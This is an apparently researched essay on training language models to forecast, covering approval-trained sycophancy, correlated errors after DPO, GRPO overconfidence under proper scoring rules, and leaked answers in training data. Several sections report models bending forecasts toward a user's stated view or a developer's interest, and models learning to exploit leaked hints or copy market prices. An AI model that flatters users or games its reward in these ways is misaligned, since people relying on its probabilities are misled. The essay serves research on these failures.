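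Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. Approval after a conversation was also a poor check in the shopping experiment, because the model had learned to win approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

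The effect of approval can't be isolated in this incident, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data and did not publish a test of each change on its own. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report whether forecasts were affected. But thumbs-up data matches the conditions under which Prendergast's theory of yes-men predicts conformity. The user who states an opinion also grades the answer, so the model can learn the grader's view from the prompt. Hired raters usually judge conversations that someone else started, and may not share the opinion in them.

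Evidence from hired raters is weaker. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study of reward models, people chose the more agreeable of two answers only about half the time. Some of the agreeable answers differed mainly in tone, for instance by calling the user's question insightful, so the study provides little evidence about how people react when a forecaster adopts their probability.

In the shopping study, Liang and colleagues used a standard test to measure sycophancy before and after training. The original Llama 3 model had a sycophancy rate of 68.5%, which rose to 70.0% after training on immediate judgments and fell to 66.7% after training on later ones. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small enough to be noise, and the shopping tasks did not specifically reward agreement with an opinion.

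### Do forecasts move toward the user?

A forecaster should sometimes move toward a user's opinion, because the user may know something, so a test has to separate this from flattery. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. A user's claim to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. If the models had treated the opinion as evidence, the claimed expertise should have changed the rate much more. However, the questions had known answers, and the models chose an answer instead of giving a probability.

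In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured shifts in stated probability, using a stranger's opinion as a control. They gave each model some evidence and asked how likely an outcome was. They asked again after saying that a named stranger expected the outcome, and again after saying that the user did. Neither the stranger nor the user gave reasons, so a larger shift for the user is hard to justify as a response to information.

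The study measures movement in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that shifts near 0% or 100% don't look misleadingly small. All six reported models moved further for the user than for the stranger. When the researchers asked for a probability once, the extra movement averaged 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o mini and 1.16 for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. A shift of 0.07 would move a 50% forecast to about 52%, and a shift of 1.16 would move it to about 76%. GPT-4o mini also moved by 0.32 for the stranger, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%, so most of its movement was deference to opinions in general.

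Only one of the three tasks in Atwell and colleagues' study was forecasting, in which models predicted how conversations would end. The other two concerned moral and cultural judgments, and the main results pool all three. The researchers judged the shifts by whether each model's probabilities stayed consistent with one another, without checking them against what happened. By that standard, agreeing with the user sometimes helped, when a model had reacted too weakly to the evidence at first.

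The same study shows that preference tuning can also reduce sycophancy. The researchers tuned Llama 3.2 1B with DPO, but ranked its answers by how well they followed from its other stated probabilities, without using human opinions. The model's extra movement toward the user's view fell from 1.16 to 0.41. The effect of preference tuning therefore depends more on what the rankings reward than on the use of rankings.

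Phan and colleagues ran the most direct test on current models and real forecasting questions. They asked for the probability of seven events, such as the approval of a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040. Each question appeared alone, with a line from a user who believed the event was coming, and with a line from a user who doubted it. The model answered each version 100 times. If its average forecast was *B* with no opinion, *F* for the believer and *A* for the skeptic, all in percent, the shifts are

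$$s^+ = \frac{F-B}{100-B}, \qquad s^- = \frac{B-A}{B}$$

Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their forecasts 1% to 7% of the way to 100% when the user was a believer, but 22% to 34% of the way to 0% when the user was a skeptic. DeepSeek moved 46% to 51% of the way in either case. At these rates, if one of the first three models gave 60% when asked alone, its forecast would rise by at most 3 points for a believer and fall by 13 to 20 points for a skeptic. Starting from the same 60%, DeepSeek would give about 79% to the believer and 31% to the skeptic.

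These numbers show that a user can move a current model's forecast a long way, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose seven questions on which earlier tests had shown movement in both directions. Each user claimed to work in the field, and an insider's opinion is some evidence. Doubt from an insider may be more informative than optimism, which could justify part of the difference between skeptics and believers. But one sentence from a stranger is far too little evidence to justify DeepSeek's swing of nearly 50 points.

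*CheatBench* also includes a question about whether the AI bubble will burst, asked by a user who is about to invest in an AI company. Models gave these users lower probabilities of a burst, as expected from sycophancy. But in earlier testing they also gave lower probabilities to a user betting on a crash, so agreement can't explain the whole drop.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated a crash as less likely when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI. The paper attributes this to the model's own preferences and treats it as distinct from sycophancy. A test that gives the user a financial stake can therefore mix the effect of the user's wishes with the effect of the model's preferences. Having the user state a plain opinion instead, as in the seven forecasts, avoids this problem.

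None of these tests compared the same model before and after training on human approval. They show that forecasts move toward users' views, sometimes by a lot, but the argument that training on approval causes this rests on theory, Sharma and colleagues' work, and the GPT-4o incident.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Conformity can also mean that copies of a model resemble each other. Forecasting systems often average several answers so that their errors cancel out, but this works less well if the answers share errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues measured how preference tuning affects this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026).

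Suppose *N* forecasters have errors with the same variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. With *n* independent forecasters it would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. A thousand copies with the same correlation are also equivalent to about 1.4.

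The researchers compared models just before and just after DPO to isolate the effect of tuning. One pair is from Tulu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the other is from Princeton. The values below for ten copies follow from the formula.

| Model | Correlation, before and after DPO | Ten copies are worth, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
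| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56, 0.80 | 1.7, 1.2 | 64.4%, 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47, 0.75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 67.9%, 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18, 0.64 | 3.8, 1.5 | 54.3%, 58.8% |

The increase appears in every pair, and the two versions in each pair differ only in the DPO step. The Princeton result is harder to interpret because the untuned model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. Further training of the smaller Tulu model on tasks with checkable answers did not undo the increase. Its correlation went from 0.80 to 0.83, a change within the margin of error.

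The models chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and made no forecasts. Copies of one model have probably learned the same misconceptions, so their errors may be more alike on this test than on questions about next month's news. Each answer was also either right or wrong, whereas a forecaster's error depends on how far its probability is from the outcome.

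A rise in correlation doesn't have to make the group worse. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each question, gives its more likely answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right on seven questions out of ten. A single copy is right 54% of the time, and the correlation between copies is only 0.03. If tuning makes the model give those same answers 92% of the time, as in the previous section, a single copy is right 67% of the time and the correlation rises to 0.67. By the formula, ten copies are then equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, down from 7.7. Yet a majority vote among enough copies is right about 70% of the time in both cases, because tuning hasn't changed which answer is more likely on each question.

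In this example, tuning removes random variation that a vote would have removed anyway. The real models may have changed in a similar way. When Begin and colleagues made a tuned Llama model choose its words less randomly, its correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.85 while accuracy stayed near 70%. They conclude that randomness contributes but is not the main cause. To separate the two explanations, a study could adjust the untuned and tuned models until their single answers are equally random, then compare the accuracy of large groups of answers.

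The loss would be more serious if tuning had drawn different models toward the same view. After tuning, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. The study has no cross-family figure from before tuning, so it can't show whether tuning brought the families closer together. Combining Llama with Qwen raised the value of a ten-member group from 1.4 to about 2.3 independent forecasters, which is a reason to mix models.

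Shared errors also differ from deference to a crowd, in which a forecaster changes its answer after seeing what others think, for example by copying a market price. Two copies of a model can make the same mistake without any contact. Copies of Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.70 in simulated markets where each could see the current price, and 0.59 in separate runs without a market. Seeing the price may explain some of the difference, but most of the correlation remained without it.

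### The missing comparison

A brief search found no study that trained one forecaster on human approval and another on resolved outcomes, then compared them on the same questions. The correctness run by Wen and colleagues comes closest in design, but its questions had known answers. The shopping study compared early with late judgments, but its outcomes were simulated and its training judgments came from a model.

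A related experiment uses a truthful judge. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines models that list the possible results of an action, such as pushing an object, and give each a probability. After training on the true distributions, a model's estimates of the hazard were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. The researchers then continued training on the judge's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, the standard preference formula from the first section.

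This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto results that never occur in the situation described, and the system began to hold back safe pushes. More comparisons did not help, because the training objective favored the distorted probabilities. When the researchers replaced the standard formula with one that accounted for the judge's actual rule, the same choices caused no such shift.

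Better raters may therefore not be enough to keep a forecaster's probabilities from being distorted. Even if every choice is truthful, training can produce the wrong probabilities when its formula misdescribes how the judge chooses. The judge in this experiment was not a person and the events were not news, so the results don't show how large the distortion from human ratings would be.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same forecasting questions. One copy would learn from ratings that people gave after seeing its probabilities but before knowing the outcomes, and another from a proper score calculated once the outcomes were known. Researchers would then compare the copies' Brier scores on later questions, how often each convinced people of a bad forecast, and how far each shifted its forecasts toward an opinion that carried no information. A third copy, trained on ratings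 that people gave after learning the outcomes, would help show whether any problem comes from rating too early or from using ratings at all.

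## Training on resolved outcomes

Several groups have trained models on resolved questions, which is one half of that missing comparison. The models usually forecast better afterward and are better calibrated. But a common step in the training algorithm pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100% even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Leaked answers can also spoil both the training and the tests.

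### From old questions to rewards

Training needs thousands of outcomes, so most developers use past events and hide later news from the model, as in the tariff example. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated yes-or-no questions from news published up to a cutoff date. They gave their model only that news, had it answer each question four times, and rewarded each answer with the log score of its final probability.

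A surprising outcome gives every answer to a question a bad score, so raw scores are hard to compare across questions. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of these studies, compares answers to the same question instead. If *K* answers earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

Training reinforces answers with a positive advantage, along with their reasoning, and discourages the others. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues omit that step, which greatly affects calibration.

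The table gives the advantages of the four answers to the tariff question from the first section, with the negative Brier score as the reward and a true chance of 70%.

| Answer | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.36 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| 70% | +0.16 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| 90% | +0.24 | −0.41 | +0.04 |

The honest answer of 70% comes out ahead only on average, over many similar questions.

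Training on resolved outcomes can require many questions. When the true chance of an event is 70%, reporting 70% beats reporting 80% by an average of 0.01 in Brier score. On a single question, though, the 70% report scores 0.05 worse if the event happens and 0.15 better if it doesn't. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't remove this noise, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

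Reusing old questions doesn't solve the problem either. In their 2025 study of Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting, in which the model started to learn the outcomes themselves.

### Gains over untrained models

The 2025 study trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with news headlines, and later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The reward was the negative Brier score. Besides GRPO, the researchers tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group average.

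| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without division by the spread, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small model matched o1, a leading reasoning model at the time. Of the two versions trained on the larger set, only the one that combined seven forecasts beat o1 by a statistically significant margin, and combining forecasts helps even without training.

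In a trading simulation, the model bought one share on each test question if its forecast was above the market price and sold one if it was below. It earned $52, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still profit if its forecasts contain information the price doesn't reflect. But the advantage over o1 was about one cent per trade, which is weak evidence that the training added such information.

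*Future-as-Label* reports larger gains. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Its Brier score fell by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a Qwen3 model seven times its size. Its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 new questions from the same generator as the training set, its Brier score fell by 19%, from 0.243 to 0.198.

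The 27% improvement depends on a poor starting point. On Metaculus, the untrained model scored barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. Its average calibration gap of 0.22 adds at least about 0.05 (0.22 squared) to its Brier score, so correcting its probabilities with a fixed formula might have produced much of the 0.068 improvement. The researchers tested a different method that needs no training, taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model, but it improved the score only to 0.239.

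Training on outcomes has also helped larger and smaller models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that this training raised the open OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. A forecaster that answers 18.8% to every question scores 22.3 on the same scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* applies GRPO to models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

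### Five scoring rules compared

Turtel and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120b in their comparison of five strictly proper rules, mentioned in the section on theory. They kept the 7,076 training questions, the number of steps and all other settings the same for each rule.

Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability assigned to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The other two scores come from the beta family, which lets a designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The table shows results on the 965 test questions. Each model answered every question five times.

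| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

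All five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. The constant forecast of 28.5% from the first section would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat that baseline by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model beat it by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage.

Beta(8,8) did worst. Its weight at a probability *p* is proportional to *p*⁷(1 − *p*)⁷, so an error near 10% counts about 1/1,300 as much as the same error near 50%. Most of the events didn't happen, and good forecasts for them are often low. The reward does little to correct errors at low probabilities, which probably explains why the model's calibration hardly improved. The model also wrote by far the longest answers, so a lack of reasoning didn't cause the poor result.

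Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias (a lean toward yes or no), more information and less noise. Less bias accounted for the largest part of the improvement in both the log-trained and the Brier-trained models. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one, and only 27% of the training questions had resolved yes, so part of what they learned may be that questions from this generator usually resolve no. This helped on test questions from the same source, but it would hurt on a set where half the events happen.

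The small differences between the best rules aren't reliable, because the main comparison used only one model per reward, trained from a single random seed. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three seeds each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the two groups had identical AUC. The log-trained models still had lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), although the worst log seed (0.063) did no better than the typical Brier run. The Brier-trained models still appeared to use more information, and the log-trained models still appeared to have less noise and bias.

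Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions. *Future-as-Label* has four authors, all of whom also work there. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such data improves forecasts. However, both papers report weaknesses in their own results, and researchers without ties to the company have found similar gains.

### When the model also chooses the answer

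An open-ended question, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister, requires the model to name an answer and give the probability that it is right, whereas a yes-or-no question specifies the event in advance. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that open-ended questions produce less noisy rewards, because a model that reasons badly can easily get a yes-or-no question right but will rarely come up with the right name. They generated about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles and used them to train Qwen3-8B.

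A plain Brier score doesn't work as the reward here. A model could name someone who will certainly not become prime minister, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* solves this by adding one point for a correct answer. If an answer has probability *P* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is

$$P - \left[(q-P)^2 + P(1-P)\right] = P^2 - (q-P)^2$$

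For any answer, the best confidence to state is *q* = *P*. The expected reward is then *P*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The sum therefore rewards honest confidence without encouraging bad answers.

The log score can't replace the Brier score in this sum, because its penalties have no limit. With honest confidence, an answer that has an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn zero, so the model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Its best guess would earn more only if that guess had at least about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correct answers would lower this threshold but never remove it.

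Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards. The first gave points only for correct answers. The second was the sum above, which they call the Brier score. The third added another point for a correct answer, so its expected value with honest confidence is *P* + *P*². The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so reporting honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward.

The double bonus matters most when the model's best guess is unlikely to be right. If the guess has a 5% chance of being right and the model reports 5% confidence, it earns 0.0025 on average with the single bonus and 0.0525 with the double bonus. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns zero with either bonus, so the single bonus gives the model almost no reason to guess.

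In training, the model behaved as this arithmetic suggests. With the single bonus, it answered "Unknown" and stated almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. The double bonus reduced this to about 4% and raised accuracy, while the Brier score stayed about as good. Rewarding only correct answers gave a worse Brier score than stating zero confidence every time. The comparison used 207 questions, all from The Guardian, but the drop in "Unknown" answers is too large to be due to chance.

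Outcome training improves calibration only if the reward depends on the stated probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows this on questions with known answers. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, a model rewarded only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.37. Adding a Brier term to the reward cut the error to 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

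### How a proper score can produce overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO can make a model severely overconfident even when the reward is a strictly proper score. They traced the overconfidence to the step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group.

Ye and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let *q* be the true probability, *σ*₁ the spread of rewards across the model's answers if the event happens, and *σ*₀ the spread if it doesn't. In large groups, the division makes training aim for

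$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0}$$

instead of *q*. (The formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.) The two targets are equal only if the spreads are equal or the outcome is certain.

Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's answers have settled close to 70%. With the Brier score, a small change in a forecast *p* changes the reward in proportion to 1 − *p* if the event happens and to *p* if it doesn't. The spreads are therefore in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7, and the target becomes

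$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7} \approx 0.84$$

The target rises again as the model's answers approach it. Once the answers cluster around 84%, the target is about 93%, and once they reach 93%, it is about 97%. If the true probability is below one half, the same process drives forecasts toward zero. The log score produces the same targets.

To see why, suppose the model answers 68%, 69%, 71% and 72% when the true chance is 70%.

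| Answer | Average advantage | Average advantage after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | −0.00015 | −0.52 |
| 69% | +0.00015 | −0.24 |
| 71% | +0.00015 | +0.27 |
| 72% | −0.00015 | +0.49 |

Without the division, answers equally far above and below 70% do equally well on average. The higher answers usually gain a little, because the event usually happens, but they lose more when it doesn't. The division shrinks the large losses more than the small gains, so the higher answers do better on average. When the answers are tightly clustered, the division effectively turns the Brier score into the improper linear score from the section on theory.

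The effect is much weaker when the answers are spread out. For the earlier group of 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the target is only about 73%. A training run can therefore begin well and become overconfident later, as the model's answers converge. Bereket and Leskovec describe the same feedback loop, in which the algorithm increasingly overvalues extreme forecasts as the model becomes more overconfident.

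The first demonstration used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of yes answers. A toy model learned to pick a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, with the log score as its reward. Standard GRPO pushed the model's probability to 99% for every category with a rate above 50% and to 1% for every category with a rate below 50%. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both versions gave probabilities on the correct side of 50% for 75% of questions, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

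In the second test, which used real biology experiments, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell. Its calibration error was 0.292 with division by the group's spread and 0.036 without it. The 0.292 is somewhat worse than a careful developer would get, because the researchers kept training that version after its score on validation questions had begun to fall. Two other algorithms that don't divide by the spread, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated models.

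### The same fault in forecasting

Turtel and colleagues had noticed the problem on real forecasting questions in 2025. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share was 7.9%. One question was whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The standard version's output described this as extremely unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000.

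A high share of extreme forecasts doesn't prove overconfidence, since some events are nearly certain. But a probability of exactly zero is hard to defend for something that could happen, and the Brier score barely penalizes this error when the true probability is small. If an event has a 2% chance, forecasting zero instead of 2% worsens the expected score by only 0.0004.

Without the division, however, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. For the run on 110,000 questions, the researchers added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, along with a possible bonus for explanation quality. Gibberish became rarer, and 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges. With these additions, the reward no longer depended on outcomes alone, although none of them directly rewarded a higher or lower probability.

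Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test of the fix on forecasting. They trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. Many of their questions had more than two options, so their Brier score adds the squared errors for all options and runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Unreadable forecasts, with and without, out of 3,188 |
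|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121, 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10, 13 |

The log runs provide the cleaner comparison because about half of the difference in the Brier runs comes from unreadable forecasts, which got the worst possible score. On questions that both versions answered readably, removing the division still improved the scores significantly for both rewards. The share of questions on which the model gave the correct option the highest probability didn't change significantly. The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training on the log score with the division made the forecaster worse.

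In these runs the division made forecasts too extreme, but according to Ye and colleagues' theory it could also flatten them or shift probability between options when there are more than two. The formula assumes fixed evidence and very large groups, whereas the model sampled 16 answers that could each draw on different articles. The experiment therefore supports the theory's general prediction better than its exact numbers.

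### Better evidence or better probabilities

With the division removed, Ye and colleagues trained their full system, ALPHABET, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searched a dated news archive and forecast each event on several dates before it closed, so the researchers could use one outcome to score forecasts made with different amounts of information. They tested the system on two sets of later questions, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX.

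| Forecaster | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| ALPHABET, trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| ALPHABET, trained on several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on a single date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the question closed and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The trained model was still much less accurate than the crowd forecasts for the same dates. It typically assigned the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did, up from about half before training.

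To find out what had improved, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave each set to several models that couldn't search. The table shows these models' Brier scores.

| Reader | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| ALPHABET | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
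| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

The articles found after training helped every reader, by 0.011 to 0.016. Replacing the untrained reader with the trained one helped much more, by about 0.06, whichever articles they read. So about four fifths of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and one fifth from finding better evidence. These two parts roughly correspond to the reporting gap and the information gap in the section on theory.

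The trained reader model did better even without any articles, so some of what it learned must be general, such as how often certain kinds of events happen or how much to rely on its initial estimate. This is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to investigate each question.

Training on outcomes also makes it hard to reward work that improves later forecasts. In another version of ALPHABET, the model kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next so it could build on earlier research. This version did slightly worse than the one without a notebook. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because each reward depended only on that day's forecast, so the model wasn't rewarded for notes that improved later ones.

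The same study raises doubts about how well gains transfer between settings. Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies a fixed set of news passages with each question. The model's Brier score then worsened to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, where it had to do its own searches, but improved to 0.583 on FutureX. It also used its tools less often, 8.3 times per forecast compared with 12.4 before retraining. Part of its poor score may come from the conversion to multiple options, because the method produces one answer and the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the others.

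### Leaked answers

Outcomes can leak in several ways, most simply through the question itself. When Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer word for word, although their instructions forbade it. A language model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest.

Leaks normally make a test look too easy, but they can also harm training. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 questions without removing the leaks, it became worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for hints instead of weighing evidence. Training on 30,000 questions without leaks improved it. With all the quality filters in place, 10,000 questions produced a better model than the 30,000 leak-free ones.

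News articles can leak answers too. Search engines sometimes return pages that their publishers updated after the stated date, and later events can affect which results rank highest. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly archives and gave the model only articles from at least a month before each question resolved. This is safer, but the model doesn't see the latest news, which a real forecaster would have.

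The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Suppose that in June a developer collects every resolved question about whether something will happen by December. Most of these will have resolved early because the event happened, so a model could do well by answering yes. To avoid this in their 2025 test set, Turtel and colleagues included only questions whose original closing date had passed.

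A model may also remember the outcome from its original training. GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025, before any of the events used to train ALPHABET had resolved, so it can't have memorized their outcomes. Memorization is harder to rule out for *Future-as-Label*, because its test forecasts start in February 2025, but the Qwen3 models came out in April 2025 and, as Chandak and colleagues note, their developers gave no official knowledge cutoff. Memory probably didn't help much, because before forecasting training the model did little better on those questions than a constant forecast of 50%.

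### Training on live questions

Training on events that haven't happened yet is the surest protection against leaks. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) did this with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each evening, the models searched the web and gave probabilities for 500 events due to resolve the next day. The system saved their work, looked up the outcomes a day later, and updated the models using the negative Brier score.

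After eight days of training, the researchers tested every daily version of the models on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days for all three models. This shows that delayed rewards can work when the delay is very short. One sample question is about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, and skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting a trade deal six weeks away. A model trained only on live six-week questions would not get its first reward for six weeks.

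Even with a one-day delay, the system couldn't find an outcome for 35.65% of questions at the scheduled time over five days of observation, and it discarded them. Some results were just late, but other questions were about events that organizers had postponed or canceled. Discarding questions about those events could teach a model to underestimate the chance of delays, because examples of them never reach the training data.

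Han and colleagues didn't block prediction markets or betting sites from the search results during live training. A model could therefore improve its Brier score by looking up the market price and repeating it, without learning to forecast the event itself.

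## Market prices as a substitute for outcomes

Developers can also deliberately use market prices by scoring forecasts against the price instead of the outcome. A price is available the same day and is much less noisy than a yes-or-no outcome, but it can be wrong in ways that more training data won't correct.

### Less noise, more bias

Suppose the true probability of an event is *q* and a forecaster's report is off by *d*. The honest report has a better Brier score by *d*² on average, but on a single question its advantage has a standard deviation of 2*d*√(*q*(1 − *q*)). For the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, a test needs about

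$$n = \frac{16\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

independent questions. For a true probability of 70% and a 10-point error, the standard deviation is about 0.09, and *n* is the previous section's figure of about 340.

If a developer scores forecasts against prices that differ from the true probability by random amounts with standard deviation *s*, the same formula applies, with *s*² in place of *q*(1 − *q*). The table uses a true probability of 70% and an *s* of 5 percentage points.

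| Error in the report | Questions needed, outcomes | Questions needed, prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 336 | 4 |
| 5 points | 1,344 | 16 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 100 |

These savings depend on the errors in the prices canceling out. If every price is 10 points too low, the 60% report scores better than the honest 70% by 0.01 on average, and adding more questions only makes this wrong result look more certain.

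With enough similar questions, outcomes therefore become the better label. The average outcome gives a better estimate of the true probability than the average price after about 80 questions if the prices share an error of 5 points, and after about 520 if they share an error of 2 points. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, likewise recommend prices for kinds of events with few similar cases and outcomes for kinds with many. They attribute the switch to noise in the prices, but noise averages out faster in prices than in outcomes, so outcomes become the better label only if similar prices also share an error.

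Real prices share errors. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes using 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Political prices were too close to 50% on both. On Kalshi, a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before it closed had roughly an 83% chance of paying out. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days before closing. A model trained to match political prices would therefore learn to be underconfident, whereas people suspect that training on approval causes overconfidence.

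The bias can also depend on how a developer samples questions. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, though the estimate is imprecise. The loss was 6.3 cents when they weighted every contract equally, and it became a gain of 4.1 cents when they grouped related contracts and weighted every event equally. These errors matter more to traders than to forecasters, because even a 19% loss on an 8-cent contract implies a true chance of about 6.5%, and an error of 1.5 percentage points barely affects the Brier score.

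### Forecasters trained on prices

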